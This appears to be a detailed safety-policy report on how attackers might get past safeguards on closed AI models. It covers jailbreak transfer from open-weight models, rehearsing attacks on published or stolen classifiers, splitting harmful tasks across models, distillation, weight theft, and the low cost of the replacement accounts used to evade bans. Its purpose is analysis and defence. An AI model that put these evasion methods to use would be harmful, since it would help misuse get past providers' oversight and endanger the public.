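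Bengio and colleagues write that malicious actors "may" be able to use open-weight models to find vulnerabilities in similar closed models. They say such flaws are harder to find using closed models alone, because providers control and monitor their use. They don't estimate how often using open-weight models this way works. Their claim covers only similar models, and the degree of similarity matters a great deal.

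### Why weaknesses carry over

Models that different companies train separately can still share weaknesses, because the companies use much of the same public text and similar training methods. Researchers first studied this in image classifiers. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) cites earlier findings that different image models tend to learn similar fragile features. An attack that exploits such a feature in one model can work on another.

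Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, looked for a similar pattern in 20 open-weight language models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They gave each model 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded its internal representation of each one, which is the set of numbers the model computes from the text. For every prompt, they listed the 100 others that the model represented most similarly. They then compared the lists from each pair of models:

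similarity = neighbour links found in both models / neighbour links found in either model

A score of 1 would mean that two models group the prompts identically. Few pairs scored above 0.5.

The researchers also tried 33 known jailbreak techniques on 313 harmful requests. When two models were similar, a jailbreak's strength on one predicted well whether it would succeed on the other, and this held for every highly similar pair. Some dissimilar pairs also shared weaknesses, so choosing an unusual model doesn't guarantee protection. The link was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

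This result concerns how well an attacker could predict transfer, not how often it happens. Angell and colleagues tested whether similarity causes transfer by training three models to imitate models from other families, using only those models' answers to harmless prompts. The imitators became more similar to the originals, and jailbreaks that worked on the imitators became more likely to work on the originals. An attacker could therefore get a better practice target by training a model to imitate a closed one, although the experiments used only open-weight models.

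Angell and colleagues conclude that developers need safeguards outside the model, such as separate classifiers. A private classifier should reduce transfer because the attacker has no copy to practise on, and an input that gets past the model's refusal training may still look harmful to the classifier. If the two safeguards fail independently:

chance of success = chance of passing the model × chance of passing the classifier

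Suppose a jailbreak developed on an open-weight model has a 40% chance of passing the closed model's refusal training and a 10% chance of passing its classifier. If the two safeguards fail independently, the jailbreak would succeed 4% of the time, so the attacker would need to try 25 such jailbreaks on average, and the provider could see every failure. In practice the failures may not be independent, since developers often build classifiers from language models trained on similar text.

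### How often attacks carry over

The most detailed recent measurements come from a public competition run by Gray Swan. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack AI agents built on 13 models. The attackers hid instructions in material the agent would read, such as an email, to try to make the agent do something harmful without telling its user. The researchers then reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others.

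| Model on which the attacks first worked | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 VL 235B (open weights) | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5; 25% to 64% on more vulnerable models |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 1% to 5% | Over 10% on every model |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 10% | 12% to 69% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | At least 50% when repeated | 44% to 81% |

Successful attacks usually transferred from robust models to weaker ones, but rarely in the other direction. Open-weight models were generally among the more vulnerable, so practising on them mostly prepared an attacker for other vulnerable models. Dziemian and colleagues published 95 attacks that had succeeded on Qwen but failed on every closed model.

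Some weaknesses were shared much more widely. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks worked across nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios. The published rates may be too high, because participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for another. The row for Claude Opus 4.5 is based on only 44 attacks.

Working attacks may lose value when a provider releases a new model. The same set of attacks succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro but 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. Part of that difference arose because participants had developed some of the attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro, while Gemini 3 Pro wasn't in the competition.

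Hijacking an agent also differs from getting a model to answer a harmful question. In a hijacking, the user is innocent and the hidden instruction comes from someone else, so a model might resist one kind of attack better than the other. The competition is good evidence that transfer depends on the robustness of both models, but its percentages don't apply directly to requests for help with weapons.

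*ContextualJailbreak* (2026) is less reassuring. It reports that jailbreaks developed on one open-weight model worked at high rates on closed frontier models without changes. This may be compatible with the competition's results. A person attacking a weak model can stop at the first simple trick that works, but a longer search may find stronger jailbreaks, which Angell and colleagues found transfer better. Attackers who practise on an open-weight model may therefore do better against closed models if they keep searching after their first success.

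The choice of practice model matters too. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) found in an earlier competition that models from the same provider had similar weaknesses, as with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. These are all closed models. If the pattern also holds between a company's open and closed models, attackers targeting OpenAI's closed models would do better to practise on gpt-oss than on another company's open-weight model.

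Defenders may also be able to use transfer. If a jailbreak written for a large model also works on a much smaller one, a provider could run each request on the small model first and treat an unsafe answer as a warning. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* investigates this idea.

### Moderation models as practice targets

Some developers publish the weights of their moderation models, which are classifiers that screen text. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two such models, which classify text under a policy the customer writes and output an explanation for each decision. A small company can use them even if it has too few examples of harmful content to train its own classifier. OpenAI developed the release with ROOST, which Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* describes as a $27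 million non-profit building open safety tools for platforms that lack access to commercial ones.

Attackers can download the same models, so if a small company uses one with a publicly available policy, an attacker can build an exact copy of its filter and test requests in private until one passes. The model's written explanations could help the attacker by showing why a request was blocked. Such a company may still have to choose between a filter that attackers can study and no filter, and a public filter does stop people who don't test their requests first.

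Companies can make this harder by keeping their policy private, so that an attacker has the model but not the rules it applies. Because the company supplies the policy with each request, it can also rewrite the policy after a leak without retraining the model. This makes the policy closer to Kerckhoffs's replaceable key than most parts of an AI safeguard are, though an attacker may be able to guess much of it.

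OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent include an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, and gpt-oss-safeguard is an open version of the same approach. For biology, OpenAI first uses small, fast classifiers to find relevant content, which Safety Reasoner then reviews. Someone who practises attacks on the downloaded model has neither those classifiers nor OpenAI's internal policies. OpenAI also notes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform the published models, so a larger business has reasons other than secrecy to train its own.

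Research suggests that attackers don't always need an exact copy of the system they're targeting. *Bypassing LLM Guardrails* (2025) found that access to a local moderation model made attacks on closed ones more effective. In *STACK* (2025), attacks developed on a stand-in set of filters also worked on a different set, although the researchers built both sets from open-weight models and did not test a company's live system.

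### Transfer to the best-protected systems

The strongest systems of 2026 combine refusal training with private classifiers that their providers keep updating. The 2023 experiments don't show how well transferred attacks work on such systems. Angell and colleagues tested no closed models, and the agent competition didn't test the classifiers that block questions about weapons. These studies show that transfer is a risk for closed models, but they are weak evidence that transferred attacks can bypass the safeguards on the most heavily guarded ones.

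Other tests give some reason to doubt that attacks developed on open-weight models would easily work on robust closed ones. FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. It didn't develop these attacks on open-weight models, but the result fits the competition's finding that attacks that work on a vulnerable model often fail on a robust one. Anthropic's paid testers, who were probably free to practise on any model, found no universal jailbreak for the company's latest classifier system.

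A skilled attacker may still be able to transfer attacks from an open-weight model to a closed one. Even if the original attack failed on the closed system, practice on the open-weight model might save time by giving the attacker a starting point to adapt. Measuring the time saved would require comparing two equally skilled teams, only one of which could practise on open weights.

### Splitting a task between two models

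An attacker who splits a task between an open model and a closed one doesn't need a jailbreak, because the closed model receives only questions its safeguards allow. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024) showed that weak models completed more malicious tasks when they could use a frontier model's answers to related harmless tasks. The combination also did better than the frontier models alone.

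Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues built a harder test in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (2025). In their threat model, the attacker has a weak model that never refuses and access to a strong one with safeguards. The weak model breaks the task into harmless-looking questions, then combines whatever answers the strong model gives. The attacker tries to finish the task without being refused or detected, while the provider tries to prevent this without blocking honest users.

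The researchers measured the attacker's gain as:

gain = share of tasks completed with the strong model's help − share completed by the weak model alone

The tasks had to be too hard for the weak model, harmful enough for a guarded model to refuse, and answerable by a strong model without safeguards. The researchers started with 4,800 machine-written questions and kept 50 on biology and some on cybersecurity. Their main results come from the biology questions, which were multiple choice. Each method could use up to 12 requests to the strong model per question.

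| Strong model | Correct answers when asked directly | With the best jailbreak tested | With the improved task-splitting method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

Splitting had the largest advantage over jailbreaks on GPT-5, which resisted the jailbreaks best. GPT-5 still refused about half of the smaller questions, so its safeguards limited the help it gave. Splitting lowered accuracy on harmless questions that a strong model would answer directly, so its benefit on the harmful questions came from avoiding refusals, not from giving the models more time to work.

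The rise from 1.3% to 50.6% overstates what the attacker gained, because GPT-5's low starting score reflects refusals, not a lack of knowledge. The proper comparison is with the weak model alone, which scored close to random guessing. With four options, as in the original questions, guessing would get about 25% right, so GPT-5 added roughly 25 percentage points.

Choosing the correct answer from a list is also much easier than building a working weapon. The researchers counted an answer as correct when three strong models agreed on it, and did not have experts confirm every answer. The weak models were Qwen2.5-7B and Mixtral-8x22B. A more capable open-weight model might answer more of the questions by itself, which would reduce the closed model's contribution but not the danger.

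Brown and colleagues argue that real misuse often involves separate questions rather than a direct request for harmful help. Before the explosion outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025, the perpetrator asked ChatGPT about topics such as ammunition and the legality of fireworks, but didn't directly ask how to build a bomb. The case illustrates why separate questions can escape notice, though it didn't involve a second, open-weight model.

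Attackers may also be able to train an open-weight model on a closed model's answers and then work without the closed model. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* that training an open-weight model on a safeguarded model's harmless chemistry answers closed about 40% of the gap in harmful capability between the open-weight model and an unrestricted frontier model.

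### Defences that remember earlier requests

Brown and colleagues measured how well Llama Guard 3, a published moderation model, recognised split tasks when it checked one request at a time. They scored how reliably it ranked harmful requests above harmless ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is random guessing. Llama Guard scored 0.71 on ordinary jailbreaks but only 0.60 on split tasks. Further training on examples of the same attacks raised these scores to 0.89 and 0.76.

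The researchers then gave the detector a memory of each user's past requests. A simple version looked at the most recent requests and worked when about half of them were harmful, but it failed when attackers sent enough harmless requests to push the harmful ones out of its memory. A better version kept up to 30 of the user's most suspicious requests, however old they were, and judged them together.

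This memory raised the score of the specially trained Llama Guard only from 0.76 to 0.79. With the larger Llama-3-70B as judge, the score rose from 0.71 to 0.86, probably because a more capable model is better at connecting separate requests. The memory added fairly little computation, with one extra model call for each new request. But attackers who mixed in many harmless requests could still greatly increase false alarms, which matters for a service where nearly all users are honest.

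The test also favoured the defender in some ways. The detector was trained on examples of the attacks it would face, and the researchers assumed that the provider could link every request to the right person. An attacker could break that link by using several accounts or dividing the questions among several providers. The provider also can't see how the open-weight model combines the answers, so it has to infer the purpose of the task from the questions alone.

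## What does a stolen or imitated copy give an attacker?

An attacker with stolen weights has the whole closed model and can remove its safeguards. An attacker with a stolen classifier can test requests privately before sending them to the live system, though the classifier itself contains no harmful instructions. An imitation made by distillation has some of the original's abilities and usually none of its safeguards.

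| Kind of copy | What it contains | What the attacker still needs | What the provider can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen model weights | Everything the model learned, including its refusal training | Computers to run it | In practice nothing |
| Stolen or imitated classifier | The ability to predict what the live system will block | Access to the live model | Train a new classifier |
| Distilled imitation | Part of the original's ability, mostly in the subjects its answers covered | A model to train, and computers to train and run it | Restrict future answers, but not take back earlier ones |

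### Stolen weights

Training a leading model costs far more than running it. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the US research organisation RAND (2024) cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimates that someone with the weights could run a leading model for less than half a cent per thousand tokens. They would also need the model's architecture (how its parts fit together), but they might be able to infer it from the weights.

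Someone who steals a model's weights could remove its refusal training, as people do with public weights. They wouldn't need to if they stole a helpful-only model. A developer that expects to keep a model private also has less reason to filter its training data or make its safeguards tamper-resistant.

### RAND's security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It then ranked five classes of attackers by skills and resources, and defined a security level (SL) for each class. A system at a given level should probably withstand attackers of the corresponding class, and each level includes all the protections of the levels below it.

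| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Hobbyists and untargeted attacks | Multi-factor login; a log of access to sensitive files |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, not on staff laptops; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Access to the weights only through software that makes copying hard; two independent layers of security |
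| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for weights not in commercial use; eight independent layers |

The report lists 38 ways to gain access to a model's weights, including software flaws, stolen passwords, bribery and armed break-ins. Eight are probably beyond the three least capable classes of attacker but feasible for states. A company needs protection against every method its likely attackers could use, because even excellent software security won't stop a bribed employee.

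The size of the weights gives defenders one advantage. Leading models take up terabytes of storage, so a limit on how fast data can leave the building slows a thief down:

time to copy the weights = size of the weights / rate at which data can leave

At 10 megabytes per second, one terabyte would take about 28 hours to copy. At a hundredth of that speed it would take almost four months, which gives the security team much longer to notice. RAND's experts disagreed about limiting the speed this way. Some thought it very effective and compatible with normal use, while others expected it to disrupt legitimate work without stopping thieves.

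The levels are expert judgements, and the experts disagreed most about the highest ones. Some believed the SL3 protections would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that no company could yet reach SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) proposes a first version of detailed requirements for that level.

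### What developers say about their security

Anthropic applies its own ASL-3 security standard to its most powerful models. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, updated in May 2026, Anthropic says it aims to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". It gives no assurance of how well its protections would work against future attackers and doesn't say which RAND level it meets.

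ASL-3 and SL3 are different standards, despite their similar names. RAND's SL3 covers insider threats, but in May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders from ASL-3. The company rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company's security must now cover insiders, and its recommendations for the whole industry refer to SL4. Those recommendations don't show that Anthropic itself has reached SL4.

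Anthropic accepts that the world's best-resourced attackers may target it in future. It is researching more ambitious protections, but it doubts that isolated networks will be feasible within the next one to two years. RAND's version of SL5 depends on such networks, so Anthropic is unlikely to reach it in that time.

Outsiders can hardly check any of this. Anthropic removes details of its current protections from the public roadmap so that attackers can't use them. In *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker could only estimate which RAND security level AI companies meet, because the information isn't public. The speaker also said that some developers still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, which falls short of SL2.

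### Known leaks

RAND knew of at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites news reports that a Meta language model leaked online in March 2023 and that the French developer Mistral confirmed a leak in January 2024. RAND doesn't attribute either leak to hackers breaking into a company.

In April 2026, Anthropic learned that a few contractors had used some of its models without permission, including the restricted Mythos Preview. They didn't take any weights, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), which summarises the company's account. Anthropic was able to end the contractors' access, which it couldn't have done if they had their own copy of the model.

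The small number of known cases is weak evidence that theft is rare. RAND notes that most operations by highly capable attackers run for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

### A copy of a classifier

An attacker with a stolen classifier can use it to check whether the live system would block a request, as often as they like and without the provider noticing. They can't use it to learn how to make a weapon, because a classifier only labels text.

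Take again a jailbreak that has a 40% chance of passing the refusal training and, independently, a 10% chance of passing the input classifier, so that an attacker needs 25 live attempts on average. With an exact copy of the classifier, they can discard in private every attempt that it would block. Only the refusal training is then left to chance, and the average falls to:

1 / 0.4 = 2.5 live attempts

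The provider would have far fewer failed attempts to notice.

Copies of other kinds of classifier help an attacker less. An output classifier checks the main model's answers, which an attacker can't generate in private without that model. They could practise with answers from an open-weight model, but those might differ too much to be a reliable guide. A stolen probe is useless without the weights of the model it was built for. Anthropic's latest published design starts with a probe, so a thief with only the stolen classifiers would have trouble rehearsing against the whole system.

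An attacker who can't steal a classifier may try to imitate it by training a model on a record of what the live system blocks. Kaunismaa and colleagues cite research from 2017 to 2023 in which attackers trained a model to mimic a closed system and practised attacks on the imitation. That research predates today's layered safeguards, so it doesn't show how well the method would work now. Collecting the record also takes many live requests, which the provider can see, and the imitation will make some mistakes.

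A classifier is usually much smaller than the model it protects, so limits on how fast data can leave a building do less to prevent its theft. The provider can train a replacement, but it has no reason to unless it learns of the theft.

### Distillation of Claude

Distillation is a normal part of AI development. Companies use it to turn their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is over copying another company's model without permission.

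Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of distilling Claude. It says they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges, violating Anthropic's terms of service and its ban on commercial use in China.

| Company | Exchanges, according to Anthropic | Main abilities it tried to copy | Evidence that Anthropic describes |
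|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning and grading other models' answers | Request data that led to specific researchers; shared payment methods |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, computer vision and use of software tools | Request data that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding and use of software tools | Request data, technical infrastructure and timing that matched its public product plans |

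Anthropic also compared internet addresses and says other companies in the industry had seen the same actors on their own services. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours.

These attributions are Anthropic's own. It says it has high confidence in them, but its post describes the evidence without including the underlying records, so outsiders can't check it. Anthropic competes with the three companies and uses the case to argue for US export controls on advanced chips. In its coverage of the accusations, Fortune (2026) asked where standard industry practice begins. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026), Anthropic repeated some of the accusations in a threat report that September, naming Moonshot and DeepSeek among the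 companies.

The number of exchanges also doesn't show how much the companies gained. Anthropic claims that the companies' recent progress depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models, but its post doesn't compare a model trained on Claude's answers with one trained without them.

### What an imitation keeps

Anthropic argues that models built this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. It reports no test of this, but the reasoning is sound, because Claude's classifiers stay on Anthropic's servers and a company copying an ability will collect useful answers rather than refusals. The company could still add its own safeguards against whatever it wants to prevent. For example, according to Anthropic, DeepSeek used Claude to write harmless replacements for politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to avoid censored topics.

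Better evidence of what an imitation can learn comes from Kaunismaa and colleagues' experiments with harmless chemistry answers. They measured the improvement on questions about chemical weapons as:

share of gap closed = (*F* − *W*) / (*S* − *W*)

*W* is the open-weight model's score before training, *F* is its score afterwards, and *S* is the score of a stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with its safeguards bypassed. Training on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet closed at most about 39% of the gap between *W* and *S*. Training the same open-weight model on answers from the newer Claude 4 Opus closed 71% of that gap. An old open-weight model can therefore become more dangerous when someone releases a better closed model, even if the closed model never gives a harmful answer.

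The safeguards made some difference. In a separate comparison, training on harmful answers closed 51% of the gap, compared with 34% for harmless answers, so an attacker restricted to harmless answers gained about a third less. Training on open chemistry textbooks gave little or no improvement, which suggests that the closed model added something hard to get from ordinary teaching material.

These percentages compare written answers, and nobody tested the instructions in a laboratory. An AI judge scored each answer against answers from other models. It agreed with chemical weapons experts 88% of the time about which of two answers was better, but it lowered the score for only about half of the mistakes that the researchers had planted. A single mistake can ruin a chemical procedure, so closing 71% of the gap doesn't mean that a novice would get 71% of the way to a weapon.

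The gain also fell sharply when the training answers came from more distant subjects, such as biology. If this pattern holds more widely, the campaigns that Anthropic describes would have improved the copies' coding, and perhaps their hacking, more than their knowledge of biological weapons.

Kaunismaa and colleagues used about 5,000 answers for most of their experiments, compared with the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reports. Someone copying a single narrow ability might therefore attract much less attention than a company trying to improve a general-purpose model. Refusing all the related harmless questions would make such copying harder but would also deny help to chemistry students and manufacturers.

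### Secret copies and public releases

Far fewer people can misuse a secret copy than a public release. A thief has reasons not to share the weights, since doing so could expose the theft and would help rivals. If a developer's security is good, the most likely thieves are states, which already employ scientists and hackers and so need a model's help less than a novice would.

When a model is released publicly, defenders know that attackers can get it. Researchers can measure what it can do without its safeguards, and governments and software companies can prepare for attackers who use it. If a model is stolen and nobody notices, they have no reason to start preparing. The developer may also keep assuming that its classifiers and account bans prevent access to the model's most dangerous abilities, even though these measures don't affect someone with a stolen copy.

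A secret copy can also become public if someone leaks it, and an imitation can if its maker releases the weights. DeepSeek and Moonshot have both released open-weight models.

Anthropic says it detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, so there was some warning in that case. Someone who trains an imitation for private use doesn't have to release it, and the provider's only sign of it may be a few thousand harmless-looking requests.

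## How much do rate limits and account bans slow an attacker?

A rate limit caps how many requests an account can send in a given time, and a ban closes the account. Neither stops an attacker who can cheaply open another account. Bans slow attackers mostly by making them pay for new accounts. Rate limits help mainly when the provider uses the extra time to review accounts or fix weaknesses.

### A simple model of repeated attempts

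All the probabilities in this model are illustrative and don't come from a real system. Suppose each attempt to get past a model's safeguards succeeds with probability *p*. The chance of at least one success within *N* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If *p* is 0.001, an attacker who never gets banned needs 1,000 attempts on average to succeed and has a 63% chance of succeeding within the first 1,000.

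Now suppose each attempt may instead lead to a ban, with probability *q*. All other attempts fail without consequences and the attacker tries again, so the outcome depends only on how likely a success is compared with a ban. The chance of success before the ban is:

*p* / (*p* + *q*)

An attacker who uses *m* accounts one after another succeeds with probability:

1 − (*q* / (*p* + *q*))^*m*

If *p* is 0.001 and *q* is 0.02, an account lasts about 48 attempts on average and gives the attacker about a 5% chance of success. Three accounts give about 14%, and fifty give 91%.

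Bans don't change the average number of attempts needed, which is still 1,000. They add the cost of the accounts:

average cost = (1 / *p*) × cost of an attempt + (1 + *q* / *p*) × cost of an account

With these numbers, the attacker needs 21 accounts on average. They would cost about $2 at 10 cents each and more than $10,000 at $500 each. The provider could also ban people more readily, but doubling *q* to 0.04 would only raise the average to 41 accounts.

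### When a rate limit matters

In this model, a rate limit delays an attacker but doesn't change their chance of success. An account that lasts 48 attempts gives the attacker the same chance whether they make those attempts in an hour or a week. At 100 attempts a day, 1,000 attempts take 10 days, and at 10 a day they take 100 days. That delay may deter only impatient attackers.

The rate limit matters more if the provider checks accounts on a schedule. Suppose it bans nobody automatically but reviews every account after seven days and always catches the attacker. With 100 attempts a day, the attacker makes 700 attempts before the review and has about a 50% chance of success. With 10 a day, they make 70 and have about a 7% chance. The provider could get the same result by keeping the higher limit and reviewing accounts after about 17 hours.

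But an attacker with ten accounts can make 100 attempts a day again, even with a limit of 10 per account. Their chance goes back up to about 50%, so how well the limit works also depends on the price of an account.

### Practice and learning

If private practice on a copy of the model or its classifier raises *p* to 0.1, the attacker succeeds with the first account 83% of the time. They need ten live attempts on average, so a limit of 10 a day would delay them by about a day. This example probably overstates how much practice helps against the best-protected closed models.

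The formulas also assume that attempts are independent and that *p* stays fixed. An attacker who learns from failures breaks both assumptions. If the lessons from each lost account doubled *p* for the next one, five accounts would give a 71% chance of success instead of 22%.

Repeated failure can also mean that an attacker's methods don't work on a particular system at all. Suppose half of all attackers have methods with a *p* of 0.002 and the other half have methods that never work. The average *p* is still 0.001, but a randomly chosen attacker with fifty accounts would have just under a 50% chance of success, rather than 91%.

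Providers also learn, and they can fix a weakness between attempts, which lowers *p*, or notice that several accounts share a payment card and close them all together. Fifty accounts bought with one card may therefore help an attacker little more than one account would.

The model also covers only the attempts up to the first success, but someone planning a complicated crime may need many answers. If each use of a working jailbreak still carries a 2% risk of a ban, the attacker would lose two more accounts on average while collecting 100 answers.

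### From delay to an estimate of risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could turn this kind of delay into an estimate of harm. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two kinds for misuse, one based on the claim that the model lacks dangerous capabilities and the other on the claim that the developer's safeguards keep people from using them.

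Clymer and colleagues take the second approach. They imagine a developer whose AI assistant, without safeguards, could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The novice has little relevant experience and less than $30,000.

The developer first has experts write a set of harmful requests that covers the steps of a realistic plan. A paid red team then tries to get answers, and the developer records how many requests each tester has completed after a given time.

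During this test, the developer tells testers when they would have been banned and adds a penalty to their recorded time. It doesn't actually ban them, because testers who kept losing accounts would spend less time looking for weaknesses. A second red team works out the size of the penalty by trying to get past the identity checks for new accounts. Experts adjust the result for methods the testers can't legally try.

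In the simple model above, an attacker loses 20 accounts on average before succeeding. Replacing them takes a little over three hours in total if each replacement takes ten minutes, and 40 days if each takes two days.

The next step is to work out how the delay affects an attacker's chance of causing harm. In slightly simplified notation, Clymer and colleagues write:

*P*(*r* / *Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *P*₀(*r* / *Q*)

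*r* is the number of harmful requests the attacker has completed, and *Q* is how many they would complete per day without safeguards. *E*(*r*) is the extra time they need to get past the safeguards for that many requests. *P*₀ is the chance of causing harm after a given time with an unprotected assistant, and *P* is the chance with a protected one. The equation treats safeguards purely as a delay. A novice who completes three requests a day without safeguards needs 20 days for 60 requests. If the safeguards add 40 days, the novice needs 60 days to reach the same chance of causing harm.

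Many people would give up before then, so the developer also estimates how long attackers are willing to keep going:

yearly risk = *a* × *D* × average of *P*(*t*) over the times *t* that attackers are willing to spend

Here *a* is the number of people who try each year, and *D* is the expected damage if one succeeds. To find the risk that the assistant adds, the developer repeats the calculation for a world without the assistant and subtracts the result.

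To illustrate, suppose ten people try each year, and each has a 5% chance of success, but only after getting all 60 answers. If the safeguards lengthen the work from 20 days to 60, and all ten people would work for 20 days but only two would work for 60, the expected number of successes falls from 0.5 to 0.1 a year.

### How quickly the developer has to respond

Safeguards may weaken after release, when many more people start looking for jailbreaks. The developer in the example therefore keeps testing, and retrains the model and its classifiers every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks. It also buys jailbreaks on black markets if a novice could afford them. If the estimated risk is on track to exceed an agreed limit, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

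Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly made all the safeguards useless, to check whether a month is fast enough. In the simulation, the risk took three months to pass the limit because attackers still needed time to carry out their plans.

The three months come from example inputs, not measurements. Clymer and colleagues describe their method as a toy model with very uncertain inputs, and they chose the one-month deadline arbitrarily. They acknowledge that a month would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days. The simulation also assumes that a jailbreak doesn't change the number of attackers, although a widely shared one might attract more.

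The argument also depends on a novice being unable to use more than three harmful answers a day. With daily fixes, each jailbreak would then give the novice about three usable answers. But an attacker could ask all 60 questions in an hour, save the answers and read them later.

A rate limit could prevent this by delaying most of the attacker's requests until after the fix. Three requests a day would be far too few for ordinary use, so the provider would have to apply the limit only to sensitive subjects. Such a limit might not work against a jailbreak that hides the subject from the classifier.

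### What a replacement account costs

Many online services check a new user by sending a code to their phone. Sellers get around this by receiving the code on a number they control and passing it to the buyer. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (*Science*, 2025) tracked the daily price of these codes for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. The average prices below, for the year to July 2025, come from the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. The last column gives the total for the 21 accounts in the simple model.

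| Country of the phone number | Average price of one verification | Illustrative cost of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | $0.08 | $1.68 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $2.10 |
| United States | $0.26 | $5.46 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $68.04 |
| Japan | $4.93 | $103.53 |

Jon Roozenbeek, one of the researchers, told The Star that the costs were "absolutely trivial" (*Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers*, 2025). The true cost can be higher because some verifications fail. When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts worked with one large seller and over 90% worked with another. Much of the difference came from the type of phone number, since platforms can often recognise and block the cheap virtual numbers sold to businesses.

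The study suggests that a phone check alone would add very little to an attacker's expenses. But it covers online platforms in general, so it doesn't show what an account with a particular AI company costs.

The researchers attribute the higher prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules requiring photo ID. Strict rules in one country won't stop an attacker who can register with a number from another. Russia has banned third parties from registering accounts, and sellers had stopped offering Russian numbers by September 2025, but sellers based in Russia still offer numbers from other countries.

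Paid accounts also need a payment method. Brown and colleagues argue that switching accounts to evade their defence against split tasks has drawbacks for an attacker, who needs new payment methods and may look suspicious. Banks already have to verify their customers, and AI providers might be able to build on those checks. Brown and colleagues don't estimate how much any of this would cost an attacker.

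Identity checks are probably harder to get around than phone checks. Anthropic asks some users for a physical, government-issued photo ID and may also ask for a live selfie, according to its *Identity verification on Claude*. It rejects photocopies, screenshots and digital IDs. Anyone verifying a business must also give its legal name, address and registration number. If a provider lets each person verify only one account, an attacker needs another person's documents after every ban, not just another phone number.

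Some sellers offer accounts that have already passed such checks. The security company DomainTools describes several of these shops in its *SecuritySnack*. One advertises TikTok accounts that have passed China's real-name checks, and another sells trusted Google advertising accounts for between £5 and €300. The advertisements don't prove that the accounts work, and a verified account with an AI company might cost more or less. At €300 each, 21 accounts would cost €6,300, which is far more than the phone checks would add but within the budget that Clymer and colleagues assume for a novice.

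### Resellers

Attackers can also pay others to maintain accounts for them. The companies that Anthropic accuses of distilling Claude bought access from commercial resellers. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them. It spread requests across Anthropic's API and other companies' cloud platforms, and mixed them with requests from unrelated customers.

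The roughly 24,000 accounts in these campaigns averaged about 670 exchanges each, so bans didn't prevent large-scale use. But most of the requests would have looked harmless on their own. Accounts asking for help with weapons might have been banned much sooner.

Anthropic has since tightened its checks on education, security research and start-up accounts, which it says fraudsters exploited most often. It hasn't said how much this raised the cost of a fraudulent account.

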